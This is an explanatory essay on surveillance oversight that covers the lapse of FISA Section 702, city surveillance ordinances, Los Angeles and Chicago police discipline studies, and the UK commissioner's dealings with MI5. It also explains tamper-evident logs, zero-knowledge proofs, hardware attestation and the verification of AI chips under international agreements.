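The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff published their report on 2 April 2026, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire. They concluded that the reforms seemed to be working, but that it was too early to judge them fully. Congress extended the law only until June. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and that Democratic support for renewal collapsed. The law lapsed on 12 June.

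The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection continues under existing court orders until they expire, along with the old rules and the court's oversight. The court's latest approval allows collection until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

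Congress can take the programme away from every agency at once by letting the law expire, which is an unusually strong sanction. This may be why the FBI tightened its rules so much in 2023, when the law was due to expire in December. But the threat affects careful and careless employees alike, and the government can look for ways around it. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order might not be subject to the same court reviews and audits.

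In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the leading Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees, want to do so before the newly elected Congress takes office. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports a plan to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026) describes a coalition of campaign groups that wants to keep the renewal out of must-pass bills. The question was still open in the latest reports, from the second half of November.

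The main disagreement is over whether a judge should have to approve searches for Americans. Senator Ron Wyden and the campaign groups want a warrant requirement. Supporters of the programme point out that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information reported by the NSA. That is a good argument for collecting the data, but it has little bearing on warrants, which would be needed only to search the data for an American. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board make a more relevant claim, that searches for US persons have helped prevent several threats to life and to critical infrastructure since 2023.

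The workload of a warrant requirement looks manageable at the current rate. The FBI's 7,413 search terms in 2025 come to about 20 a day, and a warrant law could make an exception for emergencies. Showing probable cause, which a normal warrant requires, is the harder problem. At least 786 of the 2025 searches were for victims, such as a company that foreign hackers had attacked, and the FBI may have no evidence against a victim. Congress could let victims consent to a search, or have a judge apply the existing three-part test. In their letter, the campaign groups ask for "a warrant or other court order", which would allow the second option.

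Requiring a judge to approve each search would have little effect on the typing errors that made up more than half of the recent failures. It would help when the FBI's lawyers and the court disagree about what the rules mean, as they did for several years before 2021. At present, the court learns of such a disagreement only after the FBI has run the searches and the Justice Department has reported them. With prior approval, the court would learn of it before anyone read an American's messages.

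## What oversight bodies achieve, and what weakens them

Part of the pressure on the FBI came from a court that could refuse to approve the next year's search rules. Many oversight bodies have weaker powers. Some can only read what an agency sends them and report on it publicly.

In the deterrence formula, access to records raises p, the chance of detecting misuse, if the body has enough staff to read them. The power to give binding orders or impose penalties raises q, the chance that a sanction follows. A body that must approve surveillance in advance can prevent some misuse. Publishing findings helps a weak body, because voters, courts or journalists may act on findings that it cannot enforce itself. But these powers may not last if the government can respond to a report it dislikes by cutting the body's budget or dismissing its members.

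| Body | Access to records | Approval before use | Orders and penalties | Publication | Funding and independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's legislature and technology committee | What departments submit | Legislature approves a policy for each technology, with many exemptions | Legislature can reject a policy; residents can sue | Policies and reports online, sometimes late or missing | One full-time employee and no extra money for the law |
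| San Jose's Digital Privacy Office | Has checked police access logs | Approves each use; city council reviews risky ones | Can reject a use or demand changes | Yearly reports | Five staff, one of them part-time |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Can compel agencies to hand over documents | Judges approve warrants; staff approve many data requests | Mainly refusal of approval | Yearly report, which the prime minister can censor | Home Secretary sets the budget |
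| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Violations that Justice Department lawyers report | Approves yearly rules, not single searches | Can order changes or refuse the rules | Censored opinions, often months late | Judges with lifetime appointments |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records | None | None | Reports | Lost three members in 2025 |

An employer or a prosecutor, not the oversight body, normally decides whether to punish someone who ran an improper search, so even a strong overseer controls only part of q.

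### Local surveillance ordinances

Many American cities have passed laws that make police disclose their surveillance equipment. According to *New CCOPS on the Beat*, a review by the campaign group S.T.O.P. and the law firm Hogan Lovells, at least 25 localities had limited police surveillance or set up oversight of it by January 2021. A typical ordinance requires the police to publish a policy for each technology and report every year on how they used it.

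San Francisco passed its ordinance in 2019. A department that wants a new surveillance technology must describe how it would affect residents' privacy, and the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, must approve a policy for its use. Departments also had until the end of 2019 to propose policies for technologies they already owned.

The San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) found that the city had 53 approved policies by August 2024, but 31 technologies that were in use when the law passed still had none. The police own 22 of the 31, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. Departments may keep using these older technologies until the supervisors approve or reject a proposed policy for them, so a department that never proposes a policy can keep using its technology indefinitely.

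Residents can sue if the city does not correct a violation within 30 days of a written complaint. The campaign group Secure Justice complained about the missing police policies in June 2023 and began legal action in July 2024. Nobody in the city government was responsible for making departments comply. The technology committee had one full-time employee to administer the law and no authority to monitor compliance. Departments investigate complaints against themselves and report the outcome, so if a department leaves a complaint out of its report, the supervisors and the public may never hear of it.

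The auditors sampled 12 technologies and found that departments had submitted every annual report on time, but some reports were nearly empty. The Fire Department's report on its drones stated only that "The technology has been used according to policy". San Jose expects more detail. Its privacy office checked police access logs for plate readers and gunshot detectors, and the published results show that 64% of gunshot alerts were correct and 19% were false alarms. San Francisco's police reported only how many alerts their gunshot system had produced.

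Many of the most sensitive technologies are exempt from the San Francisco law. The district attorney has 26 exempt technologies and the sheriff has 22, because each certified in a letter that compliance would obstruct investigations or prosecutions. A GPS tracker is exempt if the sheriff owns it but not if the police do. In 2024 voters also exempted police body cameras, public safety cameras and drones used in car chases, and let the police try other new technologies for a year before proposing a policy. But a device that anonymously counts people entering a park has to go through the full process. The auditors recommended matching the scrutiny to the risk. The supervisors rejected this, saying the technology committee already did it in practice, but the City Administrator accepted the auditors' other five recommendations.

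The audit tested whether departments filed the right documents, not whether their employees misused anything. A department with a policy for every device could still employ an officer who tracks his wife, and missing documents don't prove misuse. San Jose's check of access logs comes closer to detecting misuse, if the auditor can also see the case files.

New York's law has the same limitation. S.T.O.P. calls it one of the weakest of its kind and accuses the city's police of systematically trying to evade it. That is an opponent's judgement, made before many cities' disclosure rules had taken full effect. It is also a complaint about secrecy, and full disclosure would not by itself show whether officers were breaking the rules.

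### When Los Angeles investigated every complaint

Studies of police discipline measure officers' behaviour more directly. One of the most detailed is about Los Angeles, where the police department tightened its complaints system in 1998 and loosened it in 2002.

The change followed a scandal in the department's Rampart area, where members of an anti-gang squad had committed serious crimes. One officer had robbed a bank and another had stolen three kilos of cocaine from an evidence room. Courts overturned more than 100 convictions. From 1998 the department's internal affairs division handled every complaint against an officer.

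*Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) describes how much riskier this made police work. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998, and upheld complaints rose from 539 to 1,372. The department had removed an average of 13 officers a year for misconduct between 1992 and 1997, but it dismissed 60 in 1998. An officer could not be promoted or transferred while a complaint was open, and in 1999 the average investigation took nearly nine months. In a survey that year, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake.

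Officers responded by doing less. They called it "drive and wave", because they drove past trouble instead of stopping. Arrests per reported crime fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002. In November 2002, because of a backlog of cases, the department began letting commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. Arrests per crime began to rise immediately and were back at their 1998 level by 2006.

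Other explanations do not fit the pattern well. The county sheriff's department polices other parts of Los Angeles, including some surrounded by the city police's territory, and its arrest rate barely changed. Arrests by other agencies inside the city did not follow the pattern either. The city police did not publicise the 2002 change, so a shift in how residents treated them is unlikely to explain the recovery.

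Scrutiny may have reduced violence too. Prendergast found that police used force 35% more often per crime in the four years after the rules were relaxed than in 2001 and 2002. But street stops rose by 70%, so much of the extra force may have come from officers confronting more people rather than treating each person more roughly. If so, the earlier scrutiny had reduced force largely by leading officers to stop fewer people.

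It is unclear how much harm this withdrawal did. Homicides in the city police's area rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002 and then fell by 30% over three years, while homicides in the sheriff's area did not rise in the first period or fall in the second. However, homicide trends in the two areas already differed before 1998. Some of the arrests that officers stopped making may also have been unjustified.

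### Why honest officers withdraw

Prendergast explains the withdrawal with a model in which both suspects and victims can complain. Suspects complain about force, and victims complain when an officer ignores a crime. Let G be what an honest officer gains from trying to make an arrest, after subtracting the effort. Let w be his chance of wrongful punishment if he gets involved, n his chance of punishment if he does nothing, and L the loss from being punished. He gets involved when

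G > (w − n) × L

Suppose L is $20,000, w is 1% and n is 0.1%. An officer who values the attempt at $100 will drive past, because (0.01 − 0.001) × $20,000 is $180. The department could change his mind by cutting the chance of wrongful punishment to 0.5% or raising the chance of punishment for neglect to 0.6%. Either change would reduce the $180 to $80.

In Los Angeles, few complaints concerned a failure to investigate, because victims rarely know whether an officer investigated their case properly. In the first quarter of 2005, they made up only nine of the 71 upheld complaints for neglect of duty. *Going the Extra Mile* (2025), a study of civilian oversight in Chicago, found that the burden of complaining deters people from reporting misconduct, especially possible crime victims who have asked the police for help.

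Search systems have a similar imbalance. The person an analyst searches for may complain, but hardly anyone will know about a useful search that the analyst decided not to run. Prendergast suggests randomly checking unsolved cases to see whether officers followed up properly. An auditor of a search system could likewise review some closed cases for searches that staff should have run.

Relaxing scrutiny also has a drawback. The 2002 change was meant to get rid of trivial complaints, but upheld complaints about serious misconduct also fell sharply. By the later 2000s, residents' complaints achieved little. In the last quarters of 2006, 2007 and 2008, the department upheld 41 of 2,095 complaints about discrimination, racial profiling, unauthorised force and discourtesy, and none of those about racial profiling or discrimination. Over the same periods, it upheld 87% of complaints about preventable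 car collisions, which usually came from the department itself.

### Less misconduct without less work

Evidence from Chicago suggests that police officers can behave better without doing less police work. Ba and Rivera (2019), in *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, studied what happened when memos from the police union led officers to monitor their own conduct more closely. Serious complaints fell significantly, while crime and officers' effort did not change. The memos went to officers and not to the public, so the fall is unlikely to be due to residents becoming less willing to complain.

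After a major scandal in the same city, by contrast, complaints and crime both rose. Rivera (2023), in a later version of the work, adds that officers made fewer stops and used less force, and that arrests did not keep pace with crime. A scandal changes many things at once, including how residents treat the police, so it is a poor guide to the effects of routine oversight.

Individual investigations also seem to matter. Chicago's civilian investigators needed a sworn statement to pursue many complaints, and some supervisors obtained these more often than others. *Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022) compared similar officers whose complaints were assigned to supervisors almost at random. Officers whose cases went to supervisors who obtained more statements received fewer new complaints in the first three months. They also made more arrests than the other officers before the scandal, but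 fewer after it. The same kind of scrutiny can therefore increase or reduce officers' work, perhaps depending on how threatened they already feel.

Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach found that an upheld allegation reduced a Chicago officer's later misconduct, according to a summary in the Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*. They saw no sign that officers had moved to desk jobs or stopped working hard. But Mikdash (2023) found that internal investigations changed neither arrests nor the use of force, even when they ended in a suspension. The results may differ because total force includes much that is lawful, as it did in the body camera trials.

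Reduced police activity under oversight is not always harmful. After a federal investigation of Seattle's police began in 2011, officers made far fewer stops, especially in minority neighbourhoods. Romaine Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, found no detectable effect on public safety, which suggests that most of the abandoned stops had done little to prevent crime.

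### Britain's commissioner

The United Kingdom has an overseer that both approves requests in advance and carries out inspections afterwards. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, is a retired judge who oversees about 600 public authorities, including the intelligence agencies. For the most intrusive methods, a minister issues a warrant and one of the commissioner's judges must approve it. The commissioner's staff decide many requests for communications data, which show who contacted whom and when but not what they said.

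The commissioner's office, known as IPCO, authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024 and carried out 393 inspections, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) notes that the judges refused few applications in 2023, as in earlier years. The low refusal rate may mean that agencies prepare careful applications because they know a judge will read them, or that the judges are too lenient. IPCO could test this by mixing deliberately flawed applications with real ones and counting how many its judges caught.

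The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 in 2023. MI5, the domestic security service, accounted for 203 of them. The increase may partly reflect better detection rather than worse behaviour. MI5 had begun to audit the reasons its staff gave for examining large personal datasets, and errors in that category rose from 43 to 113, mostly because of typing mistakes. At GCHQ, which intercepts communications, errors involving bulk interception rose from 38 to 75 after staff reporting and internal reviews improved. These two categories account for 107 of the 111 additional errors.

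IPCO classed none of the 333 errors as serious. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an error legally counts as serious only if it causes significant harm to a particular person, and someone whose messages an analyst wrongly read may suffer no harm that anyone can trace.

The commissioner also depends for funding on a department he inspects. The Home Secretary, who issues warrants, sets his budget and cut it by about 4% to £15.31 million for 2025–26. Requests for communications data had grown by 31.5% since 2020. The commissioner's office, IPCO, warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

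Its power to demand documents has proved useful. In late 2023, inspectors noticed that applications from the Foreign Office referred to assessments they had not seen. The Foreign Secretary refused to provide them, the first time any public authority had refused the commissioner a document. Leveson then formally demanded them under his legal powers, and a new Foreign Secretary released them in September 2024. The inspectors succeeded partly because they knew the documents existed.

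### What MI5 did not tell its overseers

For nearly three years, MI5 failed to tell the commissioner about serious problems with its data. The law required it to delete intercepted material once it no longer had a valid reason to keep it. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment in *Liberty and Privacy International* (2023), MI5 knew by May 2016 that there was a very high risk it was breaking these rules in one of its main data systems. MI5 accepted that it should have notified the commissioner that year, but it didn't until February 2019.

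Advance approval did not solve this problem. Applications for interception warrants were supposed to include an assurance that MI5 would keep material no longer than necessary, but a judge reading an application could not see inside the storage system. Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, took the case to the tribunal, a special court for complaints about surveillance. According to a 2023 summary by Brick Court Chambers, a group of barristers, the tribunal ruled that MI5 had held large amounts of data unlawfully since late 2014, and that MI5 and successive home secretaries had acted unlawfully over surveillance warrants.

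In a later case, IPCO reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. An MI5 informant among neo-Nazis, known publicly as Agent X, abused his girlfriend. In 2020 an MI5 officer tried to stop a BBC story about him by telling the reporter that he was an agent. MI5 later falsely told the courts that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents are. This false account helped to keep evidence from the girlfriend when she brought a legal claim.

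According to IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office*, IPCO had not looked at the case before January 2022, when MI5 wrote to it about the BBC's interest. Its inspectors then found an MI5 record authorising a departure from the policy, and their draft report said that MI5 had revealed the agent's role. MI5 denied this. Leveson at first defended the finding and pointed out that MI5 had produced no documents to support its denial, but the final report, in March 2024, adopted MI5's false account.

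The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* adds that IPCO's final report wrongly said the reporter's witness statement confirmed MI5's account. IPCO accepted that this error came from its own interpretation. MI5 misled IPCO, but IPCO's staff could have asked the reporter what MI5 had told him.

The truth came out because the reporter had his own evidence and the BBC challenged MI5 in court. The prime minister then ordered an investigation under IPCO's deputy commissioner. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes "serious and systemic failures" at MI5 and says that officers failed in their duty to be candid with the courts. MI5's head began a programme of changes, which IPCO will inspect. *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts about a neo-Nazi informer* (Lawless, 2026) reports that MI5 also apologised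 to the girlfriend and paid her compensation, and that the Home Secretary promised tighter oversight.

In both cases, IPCO had legal access to MI5's records but still depended on MI5 to tell the truth about them. A log that MI5 could not alter might have helped with the data system, for example by showing that MI5 had kept files past their deletion dates. It would have helped less with a phone call to a reporter, because somebody had to record the call honestly.

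### A watchdog with one member

Governments can also weaken an overseer by removing the people who run it. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which can examine classified surveillance programmes, normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business. In 2025 President Trump pushed its three Democratic members to resign. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department during his first term, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*.

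The board's April 2026 staff report on the FBI searches therefore came out when Williams was the only member. It found that compliance had improved, called the programme valuable, and warned that the FBI might miss threats if its employees avoided justified searches for Americans. The report appeared just before Congress was due to decide on renewal, when it could have the most influence.

The board defends the report by saying that its professional staff wrote it under rules for operating without a quorum. The board adopted those rules in October 2024, while it still had a quorum and before Trump returned to office, so Williams did not invent them for this report. The staff's concern about missed searches was similar to what several FBI and Justice Department officials had already told the Inspector General.

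Critics object more to the board's missing members than to any particular figure in the report. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called the report the product of a single member hostile to civil liberties. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it "a BethCLOB report", a play on the board's initials. Senator Ron Wyden said that Trump had fired the members illegally and that nobody should fall for the result.

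The critics, some of whom already opposed the programme, have not shown that the report's facts are wrong. But a full board would have had members from both parties who could question the staff, demand more evidence and publish a dissent. Such scrutiny matters especially for a body that cannot give orders or impose penalties, because its influence depends on whether people believe it. Much of the evidence is classified, so readers who doubt the report cannot check it.

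## How auditable AI monitoring would work

The overseers of MI5 and the FBI mostly read records that the agencies kept themselves. A police department that keeps its own search log could delete an embarrassing entry before anyone asked to see it. Cryptographers have designed logs that reveal such changes, and ways to check secret searches without learning whom the police are watching.

### Hashes, chains and trees

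A tamper-evident log depends on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. If a department hashes each entry when an officer runs a search, a later edit to the entry will produce a hash that doesn't match the original.

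That helps little if the department also stores the hashes, because it can replace both. The next step is to chain the entries, so that each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

hash 3 = H(entry 3, hash 2)

Changing entry 3 changes hash 3 and every later hash. The department could recalculate the whole chain, but an outsider who already had a copy of the latest hash could see that the new one didn't match. Publishing the latest hash therefore lets outsiders detect changes to any entry up to that point.

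A long chain is slow to check because confirming an early entry requires recalculating every later link. A Merkle tree instead combines the hashes in pairs, up to a single hash at the top called the root. Changing any part of the tree changes the root, as the survey *SoK* (2023) explains. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) credits Crosby and Wallach with adapting these trees to growing logs in 2009.

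Suppose a log has eight entries. The department hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then hashes neighbouring pairs until one hash is left:

- h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8)
- h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78)
- root = H(h1234, h5678)

After the department publishes the root, a journalist obtains entry 3 through a records request and wants to know whether anyone edited it before she received it. She hashes the entry to get h3, and the department gives her h4, h12 and h5678. She combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result matches the published root, entry 3 was in the log when the department published the root, and nobody has altered it since. She does not need to see the other seven entries.

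The proof that an entry is in the log stays short as the log grows. According to *PDFS* (2018), its length increases with the logarithm of the number of entries, so doubling the log adds one hash. A proof for a log of the 230,000 plate searches in Norfolk, Virginia, would need 18 hashes. A similarly short proof can show that a new version of the log only adds entries to an older one.

### Witnesses and receipts

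The department could still cheat by giving an auditor one root and a journalist another. Each would find her own version consistent. Five independent witnesses, perhaps a court, a university and three newspapers, can prevent this. Each would keep the last root it signed, and would sign a new one only after checking that the department had only added entries to the log. If readers accept only roots with at least three of the five signatures, two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both.

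A blockchain can do a similar job by making a network of computers agree on each addition, but *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* notes that this adds overhead and delay. Having a few witnesses sign one root an hour would add less overhead.

Web browsers already use logs of this kind. A website proves its identity with a digital certificate, and a hacker who breaks into a company that issues certificates can create false ones. *TAP* (2022) describes how a system called Certificate Transparency publishes certificates in a log built on a Merkle tree and relies on a monitor to check the log's consistency. Browsers accept a certificate only if it comes with proof that it is in a suitable log, according to *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023). A hacker who wants browsers to accept a false certificate must therefore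 put it in a log where others can find it.

A plate database could follow the same rule and show results only after the search is in the log. *Accountability of Things* (2023) proposes something close to this for smart devices. A device sends the hash of each log entry to an outside "notary". At regular intervals, such as every hour, the notary builds a tree from the hashes, publishes the root and issues receipts. Police could not wait an hour for each result, but a notary could build a tree every few seconds.

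Even then, the mathematics protects only entries that reach the log. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that technology alone cannot make a log match real events. The FBI's participants filter created no log entries for over ten years, so a Merkle tree would have shown nothing missing. A department that publishes a root once a week has up to a week to remove an entry unnoticed. If Milwaukee had used a tamper-evident log, the proofs would have confirmed that Josue Ayala typed "investigation" for every search, but not whether he was investigating anything.

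### Proving that a secret search was authorised

Investigators often need to hide whom they are watching, but they can still publish a commitment to each search. Like a sealed envelope, a commitment fixes its contents without showing them. If its creator opens it later, anyone can check that the contents haven't changed.

Hashing a plate number alone would not hide it. A plate with seven letters or digits has 36⁷ possible values, about 78 billion, and a fast computer could hash them all within minutes. A commitment therefore mixes in a secret random number. One well-known version, the Pedersen commitment, is

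C = aᵐ × bʳ (mod p)

where m is the message written as a number, r is the random number, and a, b and p are public. For every possible message, some value of r would give the same C, so C reveals nothing about the message. But the sender can't later pretend that it contained a different message without solving a mathematical problem believed to be infeasible at the sizes used.

Frankle and colleagues apply commitments to American court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. Courts often keep these orders sealed and ban the company from telling the user. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, has complained that courts forget many of the seals, so that temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order. Frankle and colleagues designed a system that could reveal less than the cover sheet but let the public check more:

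1. A judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it on a public log, along with the date when the seal expires.
2. The police post a commitment to their request to the company, with a proof that the request matches the order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that it stayed within the order.

The proofs are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Imagine that a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks a woman whether he did. If she can tell them apart, she is always right, while a bluffer would be right half the time and have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The man still doesn't learn which ball is red. The court system would use a more complicated version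 in which each proof is a short piece of data that anyone can check.

Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their system, she could not have produced valid proofs, because no judge would have made a commitment matching her requests. This would have stopped her only if the company receiving the requests insisted on a proof before handing anything over.

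If the police and a company collude, they can choose not to post any records. Frankle and colleagues rely on trial judges to notice missing records when prosecutors use the data in court. That would not catch someone who spies for private reasons and doesn't intend to use the data in court. Their design also depends on judges posting their orders honestly. In 2018, MIT News reported that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges.

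An earlier design by Kroll, Felten and Boneh, summarised by Frankle and colleagues, uses cryptography to block access to data until someone has legal authority, so it enforces prior approval instead of just recording what happened. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Kroll and other colleagues, extended cryptographic checks to automated decisions. It suggested that an agency commit to its decision rules in advance and later prove, without publishing them, that it applied them in each case. An AI company that scans private messages could use this method to show that the software chose which conversations to flag and that no employee added a former partner's conversations by hand.

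Goldwasser and Park apply zero-knowledge proofs to cases where even the rules are secret in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*. Such a proof would show that an agency followed its rules, but not that the rules were good. In 2020, for example, a proof might have confirmed that an FBI search met the bureau's own interpretation of the search test, an interpretation the surveillance court later criticised.

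### Totals without the individual cases

The public may also want to know how much surveillance there is. Frankle and colleagues propose that judges use secure multiparty computation, which would let them calculate national totals without any judge revealing their own figures.

Suppose one judge issued seven orders and another issued four, and three servers are used to compute the total. The first judge splits 7 into three random-looking numbers, 50, 81 and −124, and sends one to each server. The second does the same with 4, splitting it into −30, 12 and 22. Each server adds the two numbers it receives. The results are 20, 93 and −102, which add up to 11, but no server's numbers reveal how many orders either judge issued. A real system uses much larger random numbers and can compute more complex statistics, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times. Frankle and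 colleagues would use twelve servers, one for each regional appeals court, and a judge's figure would stay secret as long as at least one server remained secure. They found the method fast enough for the roughly 900 federal judges.

Totals can still expose individuals. If an auditor asks how many residents of a town the police are watching, and then asks again leaving out one resident, the difference between the answers reveals whether the police are watching her.

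*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) offers a framework for combining these tools that divides the problem into five parts. The table applies each part to an auditor who wants to know how many plate searches had no matching police case.

| Part | What it requires | In the plate audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody sees more of the data than necessary | The auditor gets a count without seeing plates or case files |
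| Output privacy | The answer doesn't reveal the data behind it | The system refuses questions about very small groups |
| Input verification | The data is genuine | The searches match a root that witnesses signed |
| Output verification | The calculation is correct | A zero-knowledge proof comes with the count |
| Flow governance | The right people control changes to the rules | The department can't block a question without the city's agreement |

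The framework makes it easier to see what a proposal leaves out. For example, when Flock removed names from its network logs, it protected people's privacy but gave outsiders no new way to verify what officers had done. Trask and colleagues describe the tools as "not complete solutions", and an officer who entered an unrelated case number could still go undetected in this audit.

### Checking which software is running

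These safeguards work only if the monitoring system runs the software its operator describes. Hardware attestation lets an outsider check this remotely. The manufacturer puts a secret key into a chip. When the computer starts, the chip hashes the software that loads and later signs this hash with its key. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with a public list of approved versions.

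Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* is a working example. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, and Apple designed it so that nobody but the user, not even Apple's staff, can see the user's data. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's commitment to publish every production version of the software for researchers to inspect and to list each one in a tamper-evident log. A phone will send data only to a server that attests to running listed software. If Apple secretly installed a version that copied users' messages, phones should refuse to send data to servers running it unless Apple also added it to the log, where researchers could find it.

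*PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, praised much of the design but pointed out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Users must therefore take Apple's word that a signature came from a genuine, unmodified chip. A police department that bought both its plate reader servers and their attestation from one supplier would have the same problem. Using an independent chip maker would help, although someone with physical access to a machine may still be able to attack the chip and steal its key.

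Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is any good. The FBI's search system could have passed such a check every day while it included the unlogged filter. Publishing the code would at least have given outsiders a chance to find the filter. An AI company could publish the part of its software that controls employees' access to users' conversations. It could then use attestation to show that every server runs a version that logs each time an employee opens a conversation.

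### Checking the inspectors of AI developers

Some plans to verify what AI developers are doing also use attestation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines security features in AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and information from staff, including whistleblowers. It warns that these methods need safeguards against abuse.

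The inspected country would worry that a monitoring device might be used to steal its AI models. One answer is to let both sides examine the equipment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie and colleagues, proposes an open-source processor that monitors AI chips from inside a tamper-resistant case. Software updates could change the processor's rules, but they could also add code for spying, so the inspected country would want to read and approve each one.

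The inspected country could also choose the equipment at random. Suppose the inspectors bring ten identical devices, and the country installs one and takes the other nine apart. If the inspectors rigged one device, there is only a 10% chance that it is the one installed. If they rigged more, the country will find at least one, provided it can recognise the tampering.

Limiting how much a device can send out would protect large secrets even if the host missed something. At one kilobyte a day, a device would need about 2.7 million years to leak a one-terabyte model. But one kilobyte is enough for a short description of a valuable technique, so the host would also want to read each message before it left the building. Inspectors could accept that if the host couldn't change a message without invalidating its signature.

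### Estonia's data tracker

Estonia's data tracker lets residents log in to the state portal and see which authorities have looked at their records, when and for what purpose. Someone who finds a suspicious entry can ask the institution to explain it, and can complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate if the answer is unsatisfactory. Maarja Kirss of the inspectorate described the tracker in an interview with Plantera, *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*.

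The tracker covers only records held by the government, but not all of them. An undated article by e-Estonia, a government-backed promotional site, says the tracker covered four core databases at the time. The Information System Authority's *Data tracker* says the authority supplies a technical standard, but each database's owner has to build its own connection. A research proposal from the University of Tartu lists information the tracker may not show, including which details were viewed, whether an employee or an automated system viewed them, and why. This partly conflicts with Kirss's description, perhaps because databases report different amounts of detail or because the tracker has changed.

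Residents also have many entries to check. The software company Nortal counts about 1.3 million requests a day to the population register from 171 organisations, or nearly one request per resident per day. If one request in ten appeared in residents' trackers, the average resident would have about 35 entries a year to check from that register alone. Most would come from routine automated processes, which could make snooping by an official harder to spot.

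In the best-documented discovery, the tracker revealed that many institutions' automated systems were making broader queries than the law allowed, according to ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale*. A resident might see that a doctor had opened her records though she had not been to one in a long time. As with the FBI's default setting, the log helped find a software fault that had affected many people.

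The evidence that it deters curious officials is weaker. Kirss says it prevents violations because officials know people can check, and gives the example of a doctor who looks up a neighbour, but she offers no figures. Fines are typically no more than €100, although Iro, a spokeswoman for the inspectorate, puts the maximum at €1,600 for looking without a valid reason and €2,400 if the person passes the data on. Even if the neighbour had a 50% chance of noticing and half of such cases led to a €100 fine, the doctor's expected fine would be only €25. Any deterrence would have to come mostly from embarrassment or fear for his job.

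Penalties also seem to be rare. The inspectorate (Andmekaitse Inspektsioon, 2025) opened 12 misdemeanour cases of all kinds in 2024. In its yearbook, *2025 Aastaraamat*, director general Pille Lehis reports record complaints and budget cuts, and says that imposing data protection fines in Estonia has been difficult.

If databases joined the tracker at different times, researchers could measure its effect by comparing suspicious lookups in databases that had joined with those in databases that had not.

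### What EU law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of AI in policing, migration and border control. It does not cover systems used only for national security, so intelligence agencies can largely avoid it. A system that only reads licence plates may also fall outside the high-risk list, because the list's policing entries focus on biometrics, profiling and the assessment of suspects and evidence.

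High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and their suppliers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. This minimum list does not include the reason for a search, so a log could meet the requirement and still give an auditor less information than Milwaukee's did.

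The Act also requires suppliers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them, and public authorities to register their use of them. The public will be able to search most of the database. But under *Article 49*, police, migration and border systems go into a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see.

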